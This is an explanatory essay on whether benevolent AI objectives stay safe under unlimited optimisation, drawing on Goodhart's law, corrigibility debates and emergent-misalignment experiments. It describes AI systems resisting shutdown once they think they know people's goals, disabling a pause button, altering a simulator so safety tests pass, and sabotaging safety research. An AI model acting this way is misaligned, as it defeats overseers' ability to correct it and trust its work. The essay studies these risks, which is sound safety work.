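# Are benevolent objectives any safer to pursue without limits than harmful ones?

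## What the question means

An objective is what a system or programme works to achieve, as written down or trained into the system. For example, a health ministry might set a number of vaccinations for the year, or a developer might train an AI model to earn high ratings from its users. Most such objectives are benevolent, meaning that people chose them because achieving them should help someone, though it may not. A harmful objective is one whose achievement is itself the harm, such as spreading a disease. The question is how much protection a good purpose gives when someone pursues the objective as hard as they can. The answer matters for both AI safety and the running of public programmes.

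The common intuition is that a benevolent objective is much safer than a harmful one, however hard a system pursues it. If a system is trying to cure disease, trying harder should produce more cures, and its mistakes should be small and easy to fix because nobody involved wants the damage. A system that is trying to spread disease does more harm the better it works. On this view, giving more power to a system with a good aim is a fairly minor worry.

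*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) rejects the idea that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. People still propose versions of this idea. Elon Musk, introducing the AI company xAI, called a "maximally curious and truth-seeking" system the safest kind to build (Fortune, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expects any capable AI agent to try to stay alive and gain control, and he proposes giving such systems something like a mother's care for her baby (Fortune, 2025). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, claimed more cautiously in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that a very capable medical AI would pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" than a general one. He also expects specialist models, such as those for battery storage or new molecules, to carry "virtually no existential risk whatsoever" (The Star, 2025). But his reasons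 are mostly that these systems would stay within one field and have little autonomy, which supports limits at least as much as good aims.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people infer safety from benefit. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated an experiment from 2000, this time with 1,552 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on a ten-point scale, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Judged risk fell by about 0.6 points after texts that stressed high benefits, but barely changed after texts that played the benefits down. The experiment does not establish why this happens, and it concerned technologies rather than the aims of an agent. It does not show that the intuition is false, but it suggests that people can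 come to feel safe about something merely by hearing how useful it is, which is a reason to check the intuition.

### Three senses of "without limits"

A pursuit can lack a stopping point. "Vaccinate every child in the district" ends when the last child is vaccinated, while "give as many vaccinations as possible" never ends. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) recalls the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns because it keeps going. Carrying water is a harmless task, but the apprentice needed to set a level that counted as enough.

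A pursuit can also have no limits on its means. Staff who must reach a vaccination figure could open evening clinics, pay parents, threaten them, or record injections that nobody gave. If only the figure counts, they would choose whichever method is cheapest.

Or the objective may give no weight to side effects. The smallest gain on the objective then justifies any loss elsewhere. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe the worry that even if an advanced system's goals are harmless, the side effects of pursuing them may be quite harmful. They trace this worry to Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others.

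An objective can have no stopping point and still be limited in how it is pursued, or the reverse. The Wikipedia article *Instrumental convergence* describes a computer whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famously hard problem in mathematics, and which tries to turn the whole Earth into computing machinery to help with the calculation. A finished proof would complete the task, but nothing restricts the means or makes the computer consider the harm to everyone living on the Earth. A charity that raises money for cancer research year after year has no stopping point, but it keeps to the law and considers its neighbours, and few people worry about it. So "safe without limits" could be true in one sense and false in the other.

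### The purpose and the objective as written

An objective's content is distinct from the reason for choosing it. The true value is everything the people who chose the objective care about, including what they left out of it. True value is usually hard to measure, so designers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as test scores or the number of operations performed. Wiener gave the example of a machine that plays war games. If the rules for victory differ from what the country wishes for, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival, however patriotic its builders are.

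AI systems have a further gap, because training does not reliably produce a system that pursues the written objective. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) distinguish the developer's intent, the objective as specified, and the behaviour that training yields. A model with limited size, training data and computing time will miss even a perfectly written objective by some margin. In one of their examples, an image model trained to recognize insects can fail when an insect appears against an unusual background, because it learned to associate foliage with insects. Public programmes have roughly similar gaps between a minister's purpose, the target number in the circular, and what clinic staff do to reach that number.

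The intuition that benevolent objectives are safer to pursue without limits would be right about a complete objective, one that left out nothing people care about. Pursuing it harder would produce more of what everyone wanted. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) say that the failures they discuss would not come up if a system directly optimized what people want. The dispute is over the benevolent objectives that actually exist, nearly all of which are proxies for what people want.

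### How a proxy fails

Optimization pressure is how hard and how widely someone searches the available options for those that score highest on the objective. Maier and colleagues formalize this as ranking all the candidates by the proxy and keeping only the top fraction, where a smaller fraction means greater pressure. The extreme case is a maximizer, an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected score.

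People usually choose a proxy because it rises and falls with true value under ordinary conditions. But as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out, a positive correlation in some reference set of cases does not establish that the policy with the highest proxy also has the highest true value. Overoptimization means pushing a proxy past the point where true value stops rising and starts to fall. People often call it Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

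- Regressional: a high score reflects partly true value and partly luck or error, so whoever picks the top scorers gets less than the scores promised. A coach who recruits basketball players on height alone will be disappointed in this way.
- Extremal: strong pressure leads into unfamiliar territory where the old relationship no longer holds. A gauge that measures ordinary winds correctly may read too low in a gale beyond its design limits, and then it is a poor guide to wind damage.
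- Causal: someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses true value. A teacher who changes the grades has not taught anybody anything.
- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own learn what the proxy is and exploit it. In the standard story, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

The regressional kind is the mildest. Alone, it makes the results worse than the scores suggested, but the higher-scoring option is still the better bet. With the other three, extra effort can be wasted or do damage. Demski and Garrabrant add that the four tend to appear as pressure rises, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A proxy that worked well in a mild trial may therefore fail later with little warning. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can predict the point at which a proxy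 will fail, because that would require a mathematical description of what the proxy failed to capture.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* states that these four mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimization does not always lower true value. The outcome depends largely on the measure, the options and the surroundings. None of the mechanisms depends on whether the person who chose the proxy meant well. A saboteur who used a proxy for damage would run into the same problems, and would probably do less damage than planned.

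### A hundred hours of care

An example shows how a good aim can end badly. Suppose a health department divides 100 hours of staff time between vaccinations (x hours) and all other care (y hours), and the true value of its work is √x + √y. The square roots express diminishing returns. The first hour of either kind adds 1.0 to true value, and the hundredth adds only about 0.05. The department's objective counts only vaccinations.

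| Vaccination hours (x) | Other care (y) | True value (√x + √y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The department starts with 10 hours of vaccination, which is too few. As it moves hours across, the proxy and true value rise together, and anyone who checked the figures would correctly conclude that the programme was working. True value peaks at 50 hours, but the proxy keeps rising as before. By 90 hours, true value has fallen back to its starting level. The harm from moving the last ten hours exceeds the gain from moving the first forty. Moving the final hour adds 0.05 to true value through vaccination but subtracts 1.0 by ending all other care.

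The end point, 10.0, is the lowest true value possible while the department uses all its hours. No vaccination at all gives the same figure. So if every hour must go to some kind of care, someone trying to do harm could not push the true value any lower than someone trying only to vaccinate as many people as possible. The department reached this point without anyone lying, breaking a rule or wishing anyone ill, because it set no limit on vaccination and gave no weight to the care it was cutting. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the same structure in general form, with a shared resource and an objective that omits some of what people value.

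If hours can go unused, an agent that aims at harm will leave all 100 idle, so x = y = 0 and true value is 0. The vaccinator would never do this, because idle hours produce no vaccinations. The good proxy therefore leaves some true value even when it is fully optimized, and under these rules the harmful aim ends worse, with a true value of 0 compared with 10.

How reassuring that difference is depends on the formula. Adding the two square roots assumes that plenty of one kind of care can make up for having none of the other. If we multiply them instead, each kind of care is useless without the other. True value is then 30 at the starting point, 50 at the even split, and 0 when everything goes to vaccination, the same value the harmful agent achieves. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a case of this kind on a far larger scale, in which an AI system maximizes one part of human consumption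 and sets the other to its minimum, typically zero, because providing it uses resources and earns no credit. People die if the neglected part is fresh water or oxygen.

### Where the three views part

One view is that a good aim is safer. Its supporters can point to the 10 against 0, and add that people who mean well will usually notice the cuts to other care and stop short of 100. A second view is that the aim makes little difference at full pressure, because a strong enough search strips away whatever the objective leaves out, which nearly always includes something essential. The two sides disagree about how much of the true value a realistic proxy retains at the extreme, and about whether a good purpose still restrains the means once the number has become the target. They can agree about mild pressure, since the vaccination programme is plainly better than sabotage between 10 and 50 hours.

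The third view, that a good aim can be the more dangerous one, depends on how many hours each agent controls, which the example has so far held fixed. People resist a saboteur but tend to give a vaccination programme staff, money and the benefit of the doubt. If, under the original formula, the saboteur wastes only 20 hours before someone steps in and the department splits the remaining 80 evenly, true value is 12.6, well above the 10.0 that the trusted programme reaches with all 100. The saboteur must control more than half the hours to do more damage than the vaccinator. Whether real harmful projects meet that much more resistance than real benevolent ones is an empirical question that can't be settled with the formula.

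## The case that a good aim is safer

The gap between 10 and 0 at the end of the vaccination example is a weak reason to trust good aims, because a different formula removes it. People who think good aims are safer have better arguments. They can point to the benefits that come before any decline, a helper's willingness to accept correction, the way good and bad conduct spread when developers train language models, and objectives whose content makes them safer.

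### Benefits come before the decline

A benevolent programme usually does some good before it does damage, because a proxy tracks true value under ordinary optimisation pressure. The health department's first 40 hours of extra vaccination were useful, for example. Sabotage does harm from the start, so stopping it early only limits the harm.

The decline also starts slowly. Ten hours past the best split, true value has fallen only from 14.14 to 14.07, and thirty hours past it, true value is still 13.4. If the department can measure true value only to within 5%, it will be sure that something is wrong at about 80 hours of vaccination. If it stops there, it keeps roughly half of what it had gained.

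This argument assumes that somebody measures true value, at least roughly, instead of only the vaccination count, and has the authority to stop the programme. It also assumes that pressure rises gradually. An AI system that compares millions of plans and jumps straight to the highest-scoring one may never pass through the useful stage. The developers could not calculate a safe stopping point in advance either, because, as Maier and colleagues point out, nobody can predict where a proxy will fail. The argument is therefore convincing for programmes that grow slowly under observation, but much weaker for a sudden jump.

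### Wanting to be corrected

An official who wants children to be healthy has a reason to listen when a nurse reports that the clinics have stopped treating malaria, while a saboteur has a reason to bury the report. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it, change it or shut it down, and some hope that a system with roughly good values would be corrigible without further effort. If people value being able to correct their machines, a machine that shares their values should value it too.

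Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument, which *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes and criticizes. He argues that an AI system that knows only approximately what its overseer wants can still tell that the overseer would prefer a better approximation. The system would therefore help people improve it and would build successors that fit the overseer's wishes more closely. Errors would shrink over time, so designers would need to get only "close enough" at the start. Christiano compares such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam.

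But Christiano's argument covers only a system that aims at whatever its overseer prefers, not one with its own fixed picture of a good outcome. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes a passage in which Christiano expects agents in general to build successors that share their own preferences, so a system with a slightly distorted version of human values would tend to pass the distortion on. The argument therefore doesn't apply to an AI system merely because it aims at something good, such as curing disease. The system would also need to care about being corrected.

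One way to supply that concern is to make the system unsure of its own objective. In an example with invented scores, a medical AI does not know whether people mainly want longer lives or less pain, but it believes that they know. Its best compromise between these goals would score 40 out of 100, whichever goal is right. If people shut it down and pursue the right goal themselves, they will score 70. Shutdown looks better, so the AI should cooperate. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents the main objection to this approach.

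It can also avoid being shut down, watch people until it has worked out which goal they have, and then pursue that goal itself, reaching 95. Once it has learned all it can from people, it has no reason to defer to them. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

Arbital accepts that this would be harmless if the system were certain to learn the right answer. But even after all that observation, the system's starting assumptions could lead it to a slightly wrong answer that it no longer doubts. It would then be the kind of "roughly good" system that the argument was supposed to show is safe. Arbital allows that a small divergence may not lead to conflict, for instance if the system expects to lose more by fighting people than the difference is worth. So roughly good values can make resistance less likely, but they do not remove the incentive to resist.

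Correction also depends on someone noticing the fault. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Builders who only fix the leaks and bad handling they find on the lake will never learn whether the hull is strong enough for the storm. Similarly, a system may support correction in every test and stop once it has gained much more knowledge and control. The essay concludes that this route to corrigible AI is almost certain to fail. That is a very strong conclusion to draw from a list of imagined flaws, and the essay concedes that this kind of exercise can exaggerate the risk. But the comparison does give reason to doubt that a good start is enough.

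A system's willingness to accept correction also helps only if the corrections are good. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* points out that overseers may hold distorted values or refuse to hear arguments against their moral beliefs, and a system that faithfully accepted their corrections would inherit the problem.

### Bad conduct spreads in training, and so does good conduct

A proxy is dangerous because of what it leaves out. That danger would be smaller if an AI system filled the gaps with ordinary decency. A decent nurse, for example, would never threaten parents to reach a vaccination target, even though the target does not mention threats. Experiments on language models suggest that something like this can happen, though in the first and most famous of them the models filled the gaps with bad behavior instead.

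In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the set as 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that had security holes. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers gave no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

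*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the experimenters had picked afterwards for their interesting results. A fairer estimate is the 6% rate on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

A control experiment makes these results relevant to good aims. Betley and colleagues trained other models on the same insecure answers, but rewrote the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Those models did not become broadly misaligned, though *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that they still wrote insecure code about as often as the others. Only the apparent purpose of the code differed, so that purpose seems to have determined whether the models became broadly misaligned.

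Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, extended the finding beyond code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect advice in every field led to broad misalignment, and correct advice did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers then found a pattern of internal activity that had grown stronger in the misaligned models, which they labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. This fits the idea that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on, and that later training selects among them.

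The size of the effect varies widely. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Misalignment usually appeared after a model had nearly mastered the coding task, and in five of the seven training runs that showed it, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. This gives some support to the hope that trouble arrives late enough for people to stop, although the task here was harmful. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four of the large models it tested. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that the effect weakens as questions get further from the training data, as one would expect of ordinary learning.

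An innocent purpose also gives less protection than the original control suggested. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 models that had learned insecure code for educational purposes. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1% when the researchers added wording that resembled the training requests, such as a remark about preparing materials for a class. Models that had learned secure code stayed near zero with or without the added wording. The same wording produced a rate of only 0.3% in GPT-4o, so the weakness differs between models. A developer who relied on the standard questions would have missed it in GPT-4.1.

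In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, ran the most direct test of whether good conduct spreads as bad conduct does. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a grader rewards the better ones. For one model, they replaced 5% of the usual training with realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. It did better than a model with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

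A second model received this training only in conversations about health, but it improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It scored 0.40, against 0.14, on a test of whether models cheat at impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating.

Part of the improvement could just be caution. The model with the broader training refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model, and 2.7% in everyday chats, compared with 1.5%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases in which neither model refused, the model with the broader training still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

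Another of their controls is some evidence against the view that a good aim is enough. They trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the special training improved seven of them. Helpfulness sounds like a benevolent objective, but it did not spread into honesty or restraint. The traits that did spread included accepting redirection, avoiding unnecessary risk and protecting people's ability to decide for themselves, which are largely limits on how a system pursues its aims.

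Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, found a similar spread in a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters. They started with a version trained only to be helpful, which gave responses rated harmful more than 90% of the time in independent safety tests. They then trained copies on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers about a single topic, either harassment or illegal acts. A larger model wrote the safe answers under one of four short ethical codes, based on consequences, duties, virtues, or obedience to humans. Across a broad range of topics, even the worst of these copies gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original.

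Together, these experiments are the best empirical evidence for the view. Training a model to behave well in one area can improve its conduct in areas the training didn't cover, which an objective such as a vaccination count cannot do. But the tests mostly measured how models answer questions and handle fairly short tasks. None of them gave a well-behaved model a single good objective and then increased the pressure to achieve it, and deployed models sometimes overreach even when their tasks are harmless.

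### Maximizing human power, softly

Some benevolent objectives may be safer than others because they leave out less of what people want. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an AI system should increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of goals, rather than try to guess which goals they have.

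To calculate one person's power, the system lists the goals that the person might have and estimates the probability, V, that the person could achieve each one if they tried. The estimate allows for human mistakes, limited information and what other people are likely to do. The system then squares each probability and adds up the results:

X = the sum of V² over all possible goals

Power is the base-2 logarithm of X, in bits. Someone who can choose freely between two certain outcomes has X = 1² + 1² = 2, or one bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, each with two different possible outcomes, can achieve any one of the four outcomes with probability ½, so X = 4 × (½)² = 1, or zero bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore rewards the system for making people's options reliable.

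The system must also combine different people's power into one total. In the simplest version, each person contributes −1/X, and a total closer to zero is better. Taking away one person's last choice between two certain options lowers their X from 2 to 1 and the total by half a point. Giving someone who already has two options any number of new ones raises the total by less than half a point. So making one person more powerful cannot make up for taking away another's last real choice. A further adjustment discourages the system from sacrificing people's power at one time for more power at another.

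The system also maximizes only "softly", meaning that it chooses at random, with better actions more likely, whereas a full maximizer always takes the best one. In the setting that Heitzig and Potham used for their experiment, if one action has an expected score of −1 and another −2, the system picks the better one 32 times as often, or about 97% of the time. They chose this design partly because their measure of power may omit something important, which a full maximizer might drive to a terrible level.

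They derive several attractive behaviors from this objective. The system would ask for confirmation before an irreversible action, because people make mistakes and waiting preserves their options. It would eventually obey, though, because a command that never works gives people no power. It would also offer people a manageable number of options instead of as many as possible. In a small simulated grid world with a robot and one human, a locked door blocked the human's way to a goal. The robot was not told what the goal was, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

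That experiment shows that the calculation can produce helpful behaviour in a very simple setting. It included only one human, so it could not test how the system would divide power between people. Heitzig and Potham also warn that a system that considered itself very helpful might disable its own pause button, because pausing it would leave people less able to achieve their goals. They add that it might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would lead them to cooperate badly. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand.

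The objective is still much better than a vaccination count, because almost anything people care about depends on their being able to pursue it. If an objective's content can make it safer, it would be in this way. But the pause button is a serious exception, since people would most need it if the system's estimate of its own helpfulness were wrong. Heitzig and Potham conclude only that the approach might be safer than maximizing a direct measure of what people want, and they call for independent attempts to make it fail.

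### Good character instead of a good goal

Forethought, a research organization, makes a broader case for building good aims into AI in *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* (2026). It wants AI systems to have "proactive prosocial drives", which would lead them to help society without waiting for instructions. For example, an AI system helping to plan a housing development might point out a flood risk and suggest better drainage without being asked. As AI systems take over more of the work of companies and governments, many small acts like this could add up to a very large benefit.

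Forethought also suggests that leaving such drives out could be dangerous. A model that learns only to obey, with no concern for anyone else, might take on the character of a sociopath, because few other characters in its training text fit that description. Forethought is unsure how strong this argument is. The experiments on emergent misalignment make it more plausible, and Del Pinal and colleagues found a further hint of support. When they trained models on the full range of safety topics, the code based on obedience to humans produced the least safe model of the four.

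Forethought takes seriously the worry that a system with a good aim might seize power to achieve it. Its main answer is to give the system virtues, such as integrity, or rules, such as "proactively flag large risks", instead of a good outcome to pursue. It says these drives should apply only in suitable situations and rank below honesty, obeying the law and accepting human control. It also recommends less training that rewards the system for pursuing these drives over long periods. Forethought admits that many of these precautions would reduce the benefit, since a system that follows virtues may do less good in a new situation than one that understands which outcome to aim for.

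This argument concedes that a good aim does not make unlimited pursuit safe. If it did, developers could tell the system to maximize human flourishing, and the precautions would only reduce the benefits. The argument makes the more modest claim that, within the same limits, a system with good character is safer and more useful than one that merely obeys. People who think the aim makes little difference when pursuit is unlimited can accept that claim, because a system that ranks its good aims below honesty and human control pursues them within limits.

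Even the modest claim has drawbacks. If developers caught an ordinary AI system sabotaging safety research, they would have clear evidence that something had gone badly wrong. A system with prosocial drives might have done so because it sincerely believed the research was dangerous, which would make the evidence harder to interpret. Forethought therefore suggests leaving the drives out of some of the systems that AI companies use internally, where sabotage could do the most damage. It also acknowledges that training can turn a rule into a goal. Developers might only want a system to develop a habit of mentioning easy ways to improve society, but training might produce one that pursues a better society directly.

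## The case that the aim makes little difference at full pressure

The experiments that favour good aims tested models under fairly ordinary pressure. Several mathematical results describe the limit, where an agent keeps searching until nothing scores higher. They suggest that, at this limit, an objective missing something essential leads to disaster even if it was chosen for kind reasons. How well they support this conclusion depends on their assumptions, some of which are strong.

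### What the objective omits

The simplest result comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. They describe the world as a list of attributes that people value, such as health, leisure and clean rivers. People always want more of each attribute, and each has a lowest possible level. Raising any attribute uses up some of a limited shared resource. The designer writes an objective that increases with some of the attributes and leaves out the rest. An agent then changes the world step by step until the objective can go no higher.

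If this process settles, every attribute the objective doesn't mention ends at its lowest level. Suppose the agent has stopped while the rivers are still above their minimum cleanliness. Making them slightly dirtier would free some of the resource without changing the score, because the objective ignores rivers. The agent could then raise the score by spending that resource on health, so it had not reached the maximum.

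The proof doesn't depend on the designer's motives or on how many things the objective leaves out. If people value 100 things and the objective includes 99, the omitted one still falls to its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. The site's value is the sum of its scores on four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four scores cannot add up to more than 100, so the total is highest, at 20, when each attribute scores 5. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers target only revenue and engagement. If no score can fall below zero, full optimization raises those two to about 7.07 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. A site that started with scores of 1, 5, 5 and 7, a total of 18, would lose value.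 In the original simulation, value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the objective included.

But an attribute can reach its minimum without disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in a second theorem that the loss can be arbitrarily large, provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also assume, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or extremely bad. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects to both conditions. The first may not hold, because an attribute's minimum may be high enough to limit the loss. The second rules out any measure of value with a minimum, although a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

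In Neth's example, value is happiness plus beauty, and resources limit how much of both the world can have. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This lowers total value if the world started with 3 units of each, for a total of 6, but raises it if the world started with 2 of each, for a total of 4. In the second case, fully optimizing an incomplete objective is better than doing nothing.

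Neth's simpler condition is that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. If that holds, full optimization must leave the world worse than it is today. This condition is much easier to judge in a real case. It is clearly true of a health objective that omits clean water, and probably false of one that omits hospital parking. Neth adds that these results concern only the long run and do not predict how soon the decline will come.

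Even in this model the aim makes some difference, like the gap between 10 and 0 in the vaccination example.

### How much a safe objective would have to contain

Designers could respond by writing longer objectives. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that the objective may need to be too long to write in practice. The paper considers an objective that scores only outcomes, not how the agent achieves them. The designer fixes this objective in advance, and a very capable agent then maximizes it. True reward ranges from −1 to 1.

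The definition of catastrophe starts from two baselines. One is the best expected result from an uninformed policy, a way of acting chosen without any information about the environment or what people want. For example, a robot that runs on a random, untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. This baseline therefore roughly represents the world before any AI system acts.

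The other baseline is the best expected result from maximizing an uninformed reward, one that contains no information about the environment or what people want. The agent pursuing this reward still knows the environment thoroughly. The agent may rearrange the world to match an arbitrary target, and very little that people value is likely to survive. Marklund and colleagues consider settings where this baseline is close to zero and the first is well above it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two.

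On this account the danger comes from competence. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its objective rewards few outages and good results on simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Everyone involved wanted a reliable supply, but the result is a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random could hardly have got a change to the software accepted. The designers could forbid this trick once they knew about it, but there are too many tricks to list in advance.

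The main theorem gives a minimum for the information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of maximizing an arbitrary goal. It grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The other quantity, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest single outcome if it tried. Dividing by p matters because any given safe outcome may be impossible in the actual environment, so the objective must identify a great many fallbacks. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome would take terabytes and that the objective would have to specify perhaps millions or billions of them, which is far more information than anyone could supply.

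These figures are guesses, since nobody has measured them for a real system, and the answer is very sensitive to them. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal achieves 0.001, and p is one in a billion. Then D is about 4 bits, and the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which fits on a memory stick. For D alone to reach a terabyte, the arbitrary goal's result would need nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point. That isn't absurd if an outcome is a complete record of everything the software ever does, since almost all possible records are gibberish.

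The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, so an agent that learns one value learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to groups of similar outcomes that share a value. They argue that the number of fallbacks could stay just as large, but the groups are still independent of one another. People's values are not much like this, since anyone who learns that people hate blackouts in January can guess how they feel about blackouts in February. The more an agent can generalize in this way, the less we can conclude about it from the theorem.

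### The right amount of restriction

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalize the agent for moving away from the best uninformed policies, which are harmless. A number λ sets the objective's weight relative to this penalty. When λ is zero, the agent ignores the objective, and as λ grows, it approaches a full maximizer.

However few bits the designer can supply, there is an objective that can be specified with them, and some λ above zero, for which the agent does better than the harmless baseline. This requires only that some of the harmless policies might be better than others in the actual environment. It works because, when λ is tiny, the agent shifts slightly toward the harmless policies that score well on the objective. True value rises if those policies also tend to be the better ones, which is possible even with a crude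 objective.

The theorem guarantees only some improvement, which might be very small, and does not show how to find the right λ. But it helps explain why a proxy can be useful under mild pressure and disastrous under full pressure.

The same reasoning gives the opposite result for a harmful objective. If the objective is the exact reverse of true reward, policies that score higher are worse, so even slight optimization lowers true value. Restricting such an agent can't make it useful, and only stopping it completely prevents the loss. The aim therefore matters a great deal when optimization is suitably restricted.

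### The reverse aim is worse still

The aim matters at full pressure too. Marklund and colleagues say that an agent maximizing the reverse of true reward would typically do far worse than one maximizing an arbitrary goal. The catastrophes they study lie above even the arbitrary-goal baseline.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) developed this point further eight months later in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, where they compare a misaligned AI system to people who cut down a rainforest. The clearing is a catastrophe for the animals, but arguably much better for them than deliberate torture. The paper also calls the earlier arbitrary-goal baseline "problematic" because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which is not obvious.

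The new definition avoids this by comparing two courses of events, one in which nobody deploys the agent and one in which the world follows a very simple pattern unrelated to what people want. An outcome is "0.5-catastrophic" if its value is at or below the midpoint between the values of these two courses. In a small grid world where the first is worth about 7.8 and the second 0, any outcome worth 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

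An example from the computer game Minecraft shows how destruction differs from malice. Suppose a player who is terrified of spiders has spent years building a city. If every block in the game turned to air or to a random material, the loss of the city would be a catastrophe for the player. A malicious agent could do worse by building a city in which every structure looks like a giant spider, which is very unlikely to result from turning the blocks to air or random materials.

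So "little difference" can mean that both outcomes are far worse than anything people would accept, though not that they are equally bad. If both are unacceptable, a good purpose is a poor safeguard. How much the outcomes differ is partly a moral question. Someone who thinks almost nothing is worse than extinction will see little difference, while someone more worried about deliberate torment will see a huge one.

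### One mistake among a billion

The results so far concern objectives that omit a lot. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives that are almost perfect. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it without limit reduces true value to its lowest possible level, the level a malicious agent would seek.

One of their examples is a railway junction where an AI system controls two switches.

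| Setting | Value to people | Value to the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system is right about three settings out of four, and a maximizer will choose the fourth. With 30 switches there are more than a billion settings, and one mistake of this kind would still be enough for a catastrophe. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no setting as perfect, only an objective without a single mistake rules out a catastrophic proxy. They get a similar result for worlds that vary continuously. Whatever accuracy developers demand, on any share of sampled states short of all of them, some catastrophic proxy will pass, because it can match true value nearly everywhere and have a narrow spike at the worst state.

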